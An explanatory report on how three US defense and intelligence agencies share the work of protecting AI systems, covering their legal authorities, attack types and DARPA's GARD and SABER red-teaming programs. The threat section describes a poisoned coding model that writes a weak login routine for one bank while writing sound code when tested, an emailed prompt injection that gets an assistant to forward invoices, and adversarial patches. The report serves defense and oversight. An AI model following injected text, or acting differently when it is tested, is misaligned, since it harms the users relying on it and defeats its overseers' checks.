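# How DARPA, the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command divide the work of securing AI

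## What are the three agencies, and what does it take to protect an AI system?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and United States Cyber Command are part of the US Department of War, as the executive branch has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. Each helps protect artificial intelligence (AI) from capable attackers, especially foreign states. DARPA pays for research. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems. Cyber Command conducts military operations in computer networks. All three are older than the AI models that now need protecting, and the most capable of those models belong to frontier AI companies, which are private firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

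### The agencies

The US government founded DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, so that no rival's technology would catch it unprepared again. DARPA still describes its mission as being to "create and prevent technological surprise". Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president requested $5.039 billion for 2027, but it has only about 220 government employees. Nearly 100 of them are program managers, specialists who each design a research program and steer the universities and companies that carry it out. The agency has six technical offices and comes under the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Its programs prove that a thing can be done, and other bodies, which DARPA calls transition partners, turn the proof into equipment. A defense that works in a DARPA program therefore protects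 nobody until a transition partner takes it up.

The NSA began as a codebreaking agency. According to its own early history, the secretary of defense established it on November 4, 1952, on President Harry Truman's instructions. The Korean War was under way, and the Pentagon wanted the codebreakers who supported military operations in one organization. The NSA traces the decision to the Second World War, when American codebreaking helped to win the Battle of Midway and defeat German submarines in the North Atlantic. The NSA now lists two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. For the first, it gathers intelligence from foreign communications and electronic signals and passes it to policymakers and commanders. For the second, it works to keep intruders out of national security systems, the government systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work,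 and helps the companies that supply the military do the same. The encyclopedia article *The National Security Agency* notes that the agency's budget and personnel figures are secret. Its director answers to the secretary of war and, because the NSA is also an intelligence agency, works under the priorities of the director of national intelligence.

Cyber Command is the newest of the three. During the 1990s the military discovered how open its networks were to attack, partly through a 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which a team of NSA programmers took on the military's defenders. The Pentagon set up one task force to defend its networks and later another to plan attacks on other people's networks. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a reorganization, and the two task forces merged into Cyber Command on May 21, 2010, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*. In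 2018 President Trump raised it to the top tier of military commands, whose commanders report to the president through the secretary of war.

Its fighting force is the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon planned as 133 teams with almost 6,200 military and civilian staff. About 5,000 were in place when the force reached full capability in 2018. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, a report by the command's head to the Senate, called the present force "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" and said the command controls nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget. The whole Pentagon had about $15.1 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2026 and requested nearly $20.5 billion for 2027, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The command conducts operations under three standing missions: one component defends the country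 against foreign hackers, another runs and defends the Pentagon's own networks, and four headquarters drawn from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines support other military commands.

The NSA and Cyber Command are both based at Fort Meade in Maryland, and since 2010 one officer has led both, an arrangement known as the dual hat. General Joshua Rudd now holds the two posts. He told the senators that the arrangement allows decisions "at the speed of war", though a commander with both jobs is unlikely to argue for giving one up. DARPA is less closely tied to the other two. Its main link to them is Constellation, an acquisition program through which Cyber Command takes DARPA prototypes and tries to get them into use before they are dropped for lack of a customer.

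Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the roles of three civilian bodies that also appear often in this report. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. It had lost about a third of its staff in the year before the guide. The FBI leads the investigation of computer intrusions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the frontier AI companies.

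### What there is to protect

Most of an AI model's value is in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training starts with more or less random numbers and repeatedly makes small adjustments to improve the model's answers. The resulting weights are stored in a file. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the file takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training and without the owner's monitoring and usage limits.

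The things used to produce the weights are also worth protecting. Training data may include private or classified records, and anyone who can alter the data can alter the model. The algorithms, meaning the methods and code a company uses to train its models, would save a rival months of failed experiments, and an engineer who leaves can take a good part of them from memory. Chips and data centers are expensive, slow to replace and dependent on power and cooling. The staff hold the passwords and the know-how. The model's behavior in use also needs protection, though this is easy to overlook because behavior is not an object. Even if nobody has stolen or damaged a model, it is no good to its owner if a stranger can make it do the wrong thing.

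The government's working definition of AI security is in Section 6 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in military and intelligence work that President Trump issued in June 2026. AI security there means using suitable protections at every layer of the "AI technology stack" to preserve the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, from the design stage until they are in use. These are the traditional goals of computer security, which are to keep secrets, prevent tampering, and make sure the system works when someone needs it. The newer part is the stack, which includes chips, servers, cloud services and networks, the systems that gather and label data, the models themselves, the security measures around them, and the applications built on top. The list doesn't include people, although the memorandum elsewhere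 allows agencies to help willing companies vet their personnel.

NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of its AI security office, describes the aim more plainly as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The agency treats this as an extension of secure software development that also covers the training data, the training software, the finished model and the model's capabilities.

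The office's name dates from September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). This executive order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It keeps the definition of AI already in federal law, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Statutes keep the old term for now, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts, according to *AI by any other name?*, an analysis by Dickey, a lawyer who works on AI. So the "AI Security Center" that NSPM-11 mentions in June and the Super Intelligence Security Center of December are the same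 office, and it has no special focus on machines more intelligent than people.

### How attackers go about it

The most direct attack is theft of the weights. An intruder might sign in with a system administrator's stolen password, find the file and copy it out in small pieces over several weeks. Nothing appears to be missing because the owner still has the model, and the owner cannot recover the stolen copy.

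Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without access to the original model's file. A rival company might open thousands of customer accounts under false names, put millions of questions to a frontier model and train its own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, but it costs far less than the original research. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The practice counts as malicious when it violates the owner's terms. Distillation is the only attack on companies' models that the White House names in its instructions on partnerships with industry, and a federal advisory in September 2026 also covered it.

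A spy on the staff may not need to hack anything. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an engineer, or threaten the engineer's relatives, to get photographs of the design notes for the next model. Insider spying is hard to detect in a computer's logs because the engineer is allowed to open the notes.

Other attackers target the model's behavior rather than its secrets. In data poisoning, they tamper with the training data so that the model misbehaves. Frontier models learn from text gathered across the internet, where anyone can publish. Suppose someone posts several hundred pages of sample code, each with the same weak login routine beside the name of a particular bank. A coding model trained on those pages may write the weak routine whenever the bank's programmers ask for help, but write sound code for everyone who tests it.

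Adversarial inputs come later, when the model is in use. The attacker designs an input or a physical object that makes the model err without touching its training. For example, a patterned sheet over a parked tank might lead a drone's camera software to label it a bus. Prompt injection is a similar attack on models that read text, which do not reliably separate the material they are to work on from the instructions they are to follow. If an AI assistant sorts a contractor's email and one message contains hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward all recent invoices to an outside address, the assistant may follow them. The danger grows with what the assistant has permission to do. If it can only summarize, the attack will produce a bad summary, but if it can send mail and run programs, the attacker can use it to do both inside the company.

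Sabotage is the attempt to destroy or degrade a system. Cutting the cooling to a data center will stop a training run. A subtler attack is to change one setting in the training code, so that the model comes out slightly worse and its builders spend a month looking for the cause.

One attack can also make another easier. An insider can hand over a password that gives access to the weights, and a thief who has the weights can study them at leisure to find inputs that will fool the original system. Theft is therefore worse than the loss of a trade secret, which matters to an agency deciding where to spend its effort.

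### Why a sealed network is not enough

Ordinary network security addresses much of this. Strong passwords, encryption, strict limits on file access and alarms on large transfers make it harder to steal weights or sabotage a system. They are much less effective against distillation, where the attacker is a paying customer, or against poisoned data that the company has collected itself.

Conventional security measures may do nothing against an adversarial input. Suppose an army fits a vehicle with a model that reads road signs. The vehicle has no connection to the outside, its software is clean and everyone who worked on it is loyal. The model receives each camera picture as a grid of numbers. It combines these with its weits through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score for every kind of sign it was trained to recognize, then picks the sign with the highest score.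 Someone then paints a few blotches on a stop sign. A human driver would see a dirty stop sign, but if the blotches are well chosen, the score for "speed limit" rises above the score for "stop" and the vehicle drives on.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which color change in each patch of the picture would most quickly raise the score for a wrong answer, make that change, and repeat until the model gives that answer. An attacker without the weights can practice on a similar model, since a pattern that fools one model often fools another. It is harder to make a pattern that still works in rain, at a distance and from an awkward camera angle, and many patterns that work on a screen fail on a road.

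The attacker fed in false information through the camera, the system's normal input, without entering the network. No file changed, so a check for tampering would find nothing. There is also no faulty line of code to patch, because the mistake is spread across the model's weights. The army has to retrain the model, add a second kind of sensor or put a person in the loop.

The case also fits the official definition poorly, because the system's integrity, in the older sense that nobody had tampered with it, was intact. In NSPM-11, the White House covers the gap with other terms. It mentions "adversarial attacks" in its definition of AI incident response, and it separately defines "robustness" as a system's ability to keep performing under varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions. The NSA and Cyber Command have guarded networks for years, but building a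 model that paint cannot mislead is still a research problem.

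## Which AI systems may each agency protect, and under what law?

A federal agency needs legal authority before it can protect anything, and the three agencies get theirs from texts of different rank. Congress passes statutes, which stand until it changes them. Presidents sign executive orders and national security memoranda, which they or a later president can cancel. The secretary of war issues directives that bind only the department. DARPA works mainly from a directive, the NSA mainly from presidential orders, and Cyber Command from statutes and a classified presidential memorandum. Most of these texts are older than the AI models they now have to cover.

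### DARPA's charter

DARPA's charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (Directive 5134.10, 2013), defines the agency as a research and development organization with "a primary responsibility of maintaining U.S. technological superiority". The agency's director may award contracts and grants to companies, universities and nonprofits, build test facilities, and demonstrate new technology to the armed forces. None of the thirteen duties listed in the directive involves defending a network, watching for intruders or responding to an attack. The closest is a power to issue security rules for the people, information and property under the director's jurisdiction.

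DARPA may guard only its own premises, but its research is not limited to them. The director may consider national security priorities and the commercial base when choosing projects, and can pay a university team to find and fix weaknesses in the kinds of model that private companies sell, as long as the team has lawful access to one. The director must also perform any other duty the secretary assigns, so in principle the secretary could order DARPA to defend something else, though such a small agency would be an odd choice.

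The charter still places DARPA under an acquisition office that Congress has broken up. The 2013 version was due to lapse in May 2023 unless the department renewed it. The department amended it in 2017, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official index of directives, still listed it in 2026. The NSA's charter directive, listed in the same index, dates from January 2010, four months before Cyber Command opened.

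### The NSA: foreign spies and government secrets

The NSA's intelligence mission is based on Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1981 and later presidents amended. The order allows the agency to collect and distribute signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes, which extend beyond military subjects. If a foreign service is planning to steal model weights from a company in San Francisco, the NSA may try to learn of the plan by intercepting that service's messages.

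This authority is for collecting foreign intelligence, though. To collect information about Americans, or inside the United States, the NSA must follow procedures that the attorney general has approved, and often needs an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The NSA may monitor a foreign thief's own network, but this authority gives it no general right to monitor the company's network for break-ins.

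A pending bill would permit the NSA director to "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. This change would concern analysis rather than collection. Presumably the agency's analysts could then combine intercepted messages with other agencies' reports on, for example, attempts to recruit AI engineers.

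The NSA's security mission has a separate basis, which changed on June 12, 2026, when President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) to rescind two earlier directives. The first, President George H. W. Bush's National Security Directive 42 of July 1990, made the NSA director the National Manager, the official responsible for the security of national security systems across government. The second, President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 of January 2022, strengthened the role by letting the director issue binding orders to other agencies. Many descriptions of the NSA still rely on these two texts.

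The director is still the National Manager under the new memorandum. The job includes approving the codes and keys that protect classified information, running a center that tests and certifies equipment, assessing how secure the government's systems are, and helping agencies that ask. The director may examine a system for weaknesses, but only after telling the chief information officer of the agency that owns it. The director's strongest power is the emergency directive. He can order an agency head to take any lawful action to protect national security systems if he knows or reasonably suspects that they face a serious threat, or has intelligence that an adversary means to attack them. An order could, for example, require every agency using a compromised AI model on a classified network to disconnect the model, even if a contractor runs the network for the agency.

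The Committee on National Security Systems now makes the lasting rules. Its four members represent the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence, the White House budget office and the NSA, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The memorandum gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the NSA director's existing binding directives, other than emergency ones, should become committee directives, and told the director to then withdraw the originals as appropriate. The NSA director can still act alone in an emergency, but he has only one of the committee's four seats for ordinary rule-making. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), is therefore about half right in saying that it "empowers" him.

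All of this applies only to national security systems, which must do sensitive work and belong to an agency or to someone working on an agency's behalf. Routine payroll and personnel systems are excluded. An AI model does not qualify just because it is valuable, dangerous or attractive to a foreign state. If a frontier AI company installs a copy of its model on a classified military network, that copy falls under the National Manager, but the original weights in the company's data center do not, even though a thief would get the same weights from either.

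Congress has given the NSA one role in protecting companies' AI. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 set out duties for the agency's AI Security Center. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, part of the annual defense policy act, added the task of writing guidance to protect AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The Congressional Research Service's summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), describes guidance against both theft and sabotage, based on identifying weak points in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain. Companies can ignore the guidance, and the section gives the NSA no right to inspect anyone.

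### Cyber Command: assigned missions and secret rules

Cyber Command's basic statute is section 167b of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. It makes the command's principal function preparing cyber forces "to carry out assigned missions", which the command does not assign to itself. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of war for cyber policy, told the House that her office supervises the command's administration, including readiness, specialized equipment and civilian staff, while operational orders come down the military chain of command without going through her (Sutton, 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). The commander also has wider powers over budgets, purchasing and personnel than certain other combatant commanders, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Those powers help the commander build a force but don't determine whom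 it may attack.

Section 394 of the same title governs that question. It directs the secretary to prepare for military operations in cyberspace and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized", in defense of the United States and its allies. The section expressly covers secret operations, operations short of war, and responses to a foreign power's malicious activity against a "United States person", a term that ordinarily includes companies. If a foreign state steals an American company's weights, a military operation against the thieves' computers can therefore be lawful, but the secretary is not obliged to order one. In 2018 Congress separately provided for action in foreign cyberspace against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them is conducting a sustained campaign of attacks on the American government or people.

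The rules on what counts as appropriate authorization are mostly secret. The main ones are in National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump signed in August 2018 and which remains classified. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, NSPM-13 focused on delegating authority to the secretary so that Cyber Command could conduct offensive operations more quickly. Before then, many such operations needed a long review among departments and sometimes the president's approval.

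Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (December 2025) reported that the administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13. If the White House has since replaced it, the replacement may also be classified. An outsider can therefore say with confidence that Cyber Command may strike back at a foreign thief with approval, but not how senior the approving official must be. Congress's defense policy act for fiscal 2026 restricts the use of funds to modify the Cyber Command commander's authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

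### Title 10 and Title 50

Officials often describe military operations as "Title 10" and intelligence work as "Title 50", after the part of the US Code that governs each. The two are harder to tell apart in computer networks than on a battlefield.

Suppose a foreign army's hacking unit has copied an American model's weights to a server in its own country. An operator at Fort Meade finds a flaw in the server's software, uses it to get in and lists the files. If the operator then copies the unit's messages to learn what else it has stolen, the operation is intelligence collection, which the NSA may conduct under Title 50 and Executive Order 12333. If the operator instead deletes the weights and disables the server, it is a military operation, which Cyber Command may conduct under Title 10. The keystrokes can be identical until the last few commands. The law distinguishes the two operations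 by their purpose and by the chain of command that ordered them, so a log of the keystrokes might not be enough to tell which it was.

The label still determines who approves the operation, which budget pays for it and which members of Congress hear about it. The secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, while the intelligence committees oversee collection. A third category is covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. A covert action needs a written finding signed by the president, but the law exempts "traditional military activities". Lawyers long argued over whether a secret military hack fell within the exemption. Congress decided in section 394 that it does, which made it easier for the Pentagon to act without a presidential finding.

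The Title 10 and Title 50 labels don't separate the agencies cleanly, because the NSA is part of the Department of War and the secretary has authority under both titles. The agencies' aims can also conflict in practice. Deleting the stolen weights may alert the foreign unit and lose the NSA a source it spent months getting, while leaving them alone lets the unit keep using the model. Under the current dual-hat arrangement, the same officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command and so represents both sides of this conflict.

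### Who guards which system

The table compares the agencies' authorities by applying them to particular systems. It covers domestic defense. "Inside the system" means operating on the owner's computers, whether to monitor or change them.

| AI system | Who sets the security rules | Who monitors it | What the NSA and Cyber Command may do inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting model on a classified military network | The secretary of war and the Committee on National Security Systems | The unit that runs it and Cyber Command's network defenders | Cyber Command defends the network. The NSA tests it and can issue emergency orders |
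| Chatbot at a civilian agency | The White House budget office and CISA, using Commerce Department standards | The agency and CISA | Help if a civilian agency asks |
| Model at a defense contractor | The Pentagon, through the contract | The contractor | The NSA helps if the contractor agrees |
| Frontier AI company's weights in a private data center | Mainly the company itself | The company | Nothing without the company's consent or specific legal authority |
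| AI tool at a power utility | Federal regulators for the main grid, states for local lines | The utility | Help through civilian agencies if they ask |

Several of these systems can change category. The chatbot is an ordinary civilian system while it answers questions about tax forms. If the agency connects it to classified files, it becomes part of a national security system, and the National Manager's rules apply. President Trump kept this division of responsibility in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026). The order makes the committee responsible for defending national security systems, the secretary of war for the Pentagon's systems and CISA for civilian federal systems.

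The government's rules apply to a model that a contractor operates for the Pentagon on a classified network. If the model is on the contractor's own business network, the contract sets most of the requirements. Standard clauses require contractors to protect sensitive defense information and to report an intrusion within 72 hours. In the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, according to the Congressional Research Service. A contractor that dislikes the terms can give up the contract, but the Pentagon is the main customer for most of the defense industrial base.

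The utility must follow security standards for the high-voltage grid. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them. The standards apply to equipment based on its effect on the grid, whether or not it uses AI, so a model that can open circuit breakers is much more likely to be covered than one that drafts maintenance reports. CISA and the Department of Energy give advice, and Order 14409 directs CISA to help local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

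The rules on who may act abroad are nearly the same in all five cases. The NSA may collect intelligence on a foreign attacker, and Cyber Command may disrupt the attacker's systems with the proper approval. The FBI can work through courts and foreign police. The system's owner may not retaliate alone, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into another person's computer, even an attacker's.

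A presidential memorandum of August 2026 made a narrow exception to the old reluctance to allow private hacking by letting vetted companies conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that hackers acting for a state are excluded as targets. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice lead the program, according to *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026). According to the Wiley analysis, a company needs the government's express written approval before it conducts an operation meant to have effects on a target's systems. The program might conceivably help an AI company robbed by a criminal gang, but not one robbed by hackers working for a foreign intelligence service.

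### Why the weights have no military defender

The frontier AI company's data center is the odd case in the table because no military agency has the standing job of defending it, even though it may contain what a foreign state most wants to steal. No military agency has that job for a bank or a drug company either, for reasons that predate AI.

A company owns or rents the computers that hold its model weights, and officials normally need its permission or a legal process such as a warrant to enter them. The National Manager's powers don't apply, because the weights are not a national security system. NSPM-12 allows the NSA director to work with private companies, but only to carry out the responsibilities in that memorandum, which concern government systems. Apart from export controls and whatever the company has promised in contracts, federal law leaves the level of protection largely to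 the company. A company with no government customers could lawfully, though unwisely, protect its weights less carefully than a contractor protects the drawings for a jet engine.

Privacy protections also make permanent monitoring harder. The networks around a frontier model carry questions from millions of users, many of them American, about their health, work and marriages. An intelligence agency that watched all the traffic for signs of theft would have access to those conversations. The Constitution's limits on searches, the wiretap laws and the rules under Executive Order 12333 all restrict such monitoring. The company may monitor its own systems to protect its service. Wiretap law also lets investigators watch an intruder's traffic with the system owner's permission, but only as part of a lawful investigation, not as permanent protection.

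The third reason is the American habit of keeping soldiers out of civilian life. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law, which includes catching thieves, unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The armed forces can still assist under a Pentagon directive on support to civil authorities, if a civilian agency asks and the proper official approves. Executive Order 12333 also allows intelligence agencies to lend equipment and experts to other departments, so NSA specialists can assist an FBI investigation. But all of this help starts with a request, usually after someone has noticed the theft. A company can shorten the delay by inviting help in advance, and in June 2026 the president told the NSA to offer such partnerships.

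### Who received the work in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 and NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security work, on June 5. Under the order, the NSA director helps set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, helps design a testing process and a voluntary framework for AI developers, and decides which AI models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". NSPM-11 names him in five provisions, on access to computing power, partnerships with companies, shared data and models, baseline security practices, and testing methods. He shares all these tasks with cabinet secretaries or the director of national intelligence, except the decision on covered frontier models, which he makes himself but must first consult others about.

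The wording also shows where the director's legal authority is weaker. The White House invoked his "National Manager authorities" for the shared data and models and for the security practices. For the partnerships with companies, it instead named the NSA's AI Security Center and described the companies as "willing". That choice fits the law, because the National Manager has no authority over a private company's own systems, so a company can decline.

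The order, NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 do not mention DARPA or Cyber Command. Both keep their current powers, because the order and NSPM-11 leave existing legal authority intact. But any new work under these documents has to come through the secretary of war, who received many of the assignments and can delegate parts of them. Horizon suggests that DARPA may take on some of the research into testing, robustness and control. The secretary could also have Cyber Command help harden the Pentagon's networks, which it already defends.

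NSPM-11 replaced the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also called NSM-25. NSM-25 had already made it policy to protect the AI of private companies and universities from foreign intelligence services. It put the director of national intelligence in charge of listing the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could disrupt or compromise. It also made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

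In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, two former officials disagree about how much the replacement changed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, especially in the principle that human commanders answer for the use of AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, puts more weight on the move of testing from a civilian standards body to the national security agencies. Both have a point about the protection of private AI, because the aim has hardly changed since 2024, but the NSA now has an explicit instruction to approach the companies, and NSPM-11 gives the Commerce Department no task.

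The public text is also incomplete. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which covered countering adversaries' use of AI, among other subjects. A president would put orders to act against foreign networks in such an annex, so Cyber Command's absence from the public text is weak evidence that it received no task.

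## What does DARPA's research contribute to the security of AI?

DARPA can fund research but cannot guard anyone's computers, so each program's value depends about as much on who takes over the results as on the results themselves.

### How a DARPA program works

A DARPA program begins with a program manager who thinks a problem might be solvable. The agency hires these managers for a few years at a time, often from universities, companies or the armed forces. Marge (2026), one of those managers, summed up DARPA's role in a set of slides as "Pivotal early investments that change what's possible". DARPA does not fund small improvements, and its call for bids on SABER, a program on military AI described below, expressly excluded research that would mainly refine existing practice.

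The manager publishes the problem, a measure of success and a deadline, and invites bids. Typically, several teams try different methods on the same problem, and an independent team tests all of them on the same tasks. DARPA can drop the weaker teams between phases. Funding ends on a fixed date, usually within five years, and before then the manager has to find a transition partner that will pay to finish the work. The fixed term keeps failed ideas from lingering, but good tools also lose their funding and engineers when it ends.

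### GARD: defenses against adversarial attacks

DARPA's first large program on AI security was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which it announced in 2019 and ended in 2024. At the time of the announcement, researchers had known about adversarial attacks for about five years and had published many defenses, but most stopped one kind of attack and failed against others. DARPA asked the GARD teams for defenses that would work against whole classes of attack, a theory of why models are so easy to fool, and a fair way to test both.

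The testing tools were the most lasting results of DARPA's GARD program. The contractor Two Six Technologies built Armory, a program that tests a proposed defense against a library of known attacks under the same conditions each time. IBM extended its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defenses that any programmer can download. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, photographed printed adversarial patches in public places so that researchers could test their models on more realistic scenes. DARPA released these tools and images to the public in 2021, and in 2024 it began passing GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

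GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) did not produce that guarantee, and in June 2026 DARPA still listed adversarial robustness as an unsolved problem. AI Quantified, a separate program that DARPA announced in 2024, looks for mathematical ways to establish what a model can do reliably, which is a more modest aim than making the model impossible to fool.

### SABER: attacking the military's own vehicles

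Researchers have mostly tested adversarial attacks on a screen or in a laboratory. According to the web page for DARPA's SABER program, they worked with "relatively pristine control compared to what might be expected on a battlefield", and nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. The Pentagon therefore doesn't know how much danger its AI-equipped vehicles are in. The danger may be smaller than laboratory results suggest, since rain, dust and motion spoil many attacks, or greater, because an enemy can combine methods that laboratories study one at a time.

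DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program aims to build a model red team for assessing battlefield AI. Its program manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, set out the program's hypothesis in a briefing for bidders of the same name (Bastian 2025). The hypothesis is that a red team can assess battlefield AI more effectively with four kinds of technique than without them: physical techniques, such as decoys and camouflage; adversarial AI; cyber techniques, which break into computers; and electronic warfare, which jams or falsifies signals. A team with more tools should do better than a team with fewer, so the open questions are how much better and at what cost.

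Bastian combines the techniques because the model is only one of the places where a system can fail. He told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). His briefing marks eight weak points in a typical system, including the environment where the military collects training data, the sensors, the link that carries their readings, the database, and the feed to the running model. For instance, an enemy who jams a drone's radio link may force it to rely on its onboard AI, and a physical decoy then matters more than it did while a human pilot was watching.

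The program's red team may break into a computer or jam a signal, but it gets credit only if the AI performs worse as a result. Corrupting the pictures that a vehicle's model receives counts, but switching off the vehicle by hacking its engine controls doesn't, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack.

#### The test vehicles and the teams

SABER has two test systems, neither built for the program. One is an autonomous ground vehicle that has to cross rough terrain to reach a goal, and the other is a small helicopter-type drone that has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without a pilot controlling it. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder identifies the ground vehicle as RACER, the product of an earlier DARPA program in off-road driving, and DARPA doesn't dispute this in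 its answer. Bastian chose the pair for their differences. The ground vehicle moves along fairly predictable paths and can carry cameras, heat sensors, satellite navigation, laser ranging and radar, while the drone moves freely in three dimensions and depends mainly on a camera. A method that works against both is more likely to work against systems the Pentagon buys later.

A vehicle with several sensors is harder to attack, because a pattern that fools a camera may not affect a laser sensor, and a well-designed vehicle compares the two. According to the FAQ, bidders should plan for effects on more than one sensor. The red team will also work with different amounts of information about its target, from nearly complete access to almost none, which should help show whether keeping a system's design secret protects it much.

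SABER's contractors work together, whereas those in most DARPA programs compete. Some companies develop the attacks, and one assembles them into a toolkit. A government team does its own research, writes the procedures and carries out the attacks with the contractors' help. The vehicles' developers form the defending blue team. Eventually, Bastian wants a software agent that takes a description of an AI system and recommends which techniques to try on it.

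#### How DARPA measures success

The red team's score, R, depends on three quantities:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the share of the vehicle's normal performance that survives the attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one and set how much each quantity counts. Smaller values of P, T and C are better for the attacker, so a high R means a damaging attack that is quick and cheap to produce.

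Suppose the ground vehicle averages 20 miles an hour without interference and 10 under attack, so P is 0.5, and that T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. If performance has a weight of 0.5 and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each, the sum in the denominator is 0.425 and R is about 2.35. DARPA wants R to exceed its value in the first experiment by 10 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. The 20 percent increase is the formal requirement and the others are goals.

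In this example the red team could meet the requirement by cutting its time and cost by about 40 percent, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be useful, because more enemies can afford a cheaper attack. But the "effectiveness" score can rise without anyone finding a worse weakness, so a reader of the eventual results would want to see P on its own. For the drone, the briefing lists "mission failure rate" as the figure to put into P, which taken literally would lower the red team's score whenever it succeeded. The briefing's general definition of P, performance under attack divided by performance without it, would correctly raise the score when an attack succeeds.

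A larger difficulty is that the score compares the red team with its own first attempt. The hypothesis is about how a team with the four kinds of technique compares with a team without them, but the public plan has no separate team without them. By the fourth experiment, the attackers will have spent nine months with the same vehicle. Some of any improvement will come from practice, and the design gives no obvious way to separate that from the effect of the techniques.

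#### Schedule, contracts and results so far

DARPA's public announcement of March 2025, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, describes a single 24-month phase. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months on the ground vehicle, nine on the drone, and a short period for writing up. Each nine-month exercise has experiments at the end of its first, third, sixth and ninth months, each lasting at least a week.

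DARPA had expected to start in early November 2025, but the known contracts began about three months later. Lockheed Martin's contract, worth up to $4.7 million, runs from February 1, 2026, to January 31, 2028, and drew 51 bids, according to HigherGov's contract database entry *HR001126CE029* (2026). SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on the same February 1 date. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million over two years, less than a third of one percent of DARPA's 2026 budget.

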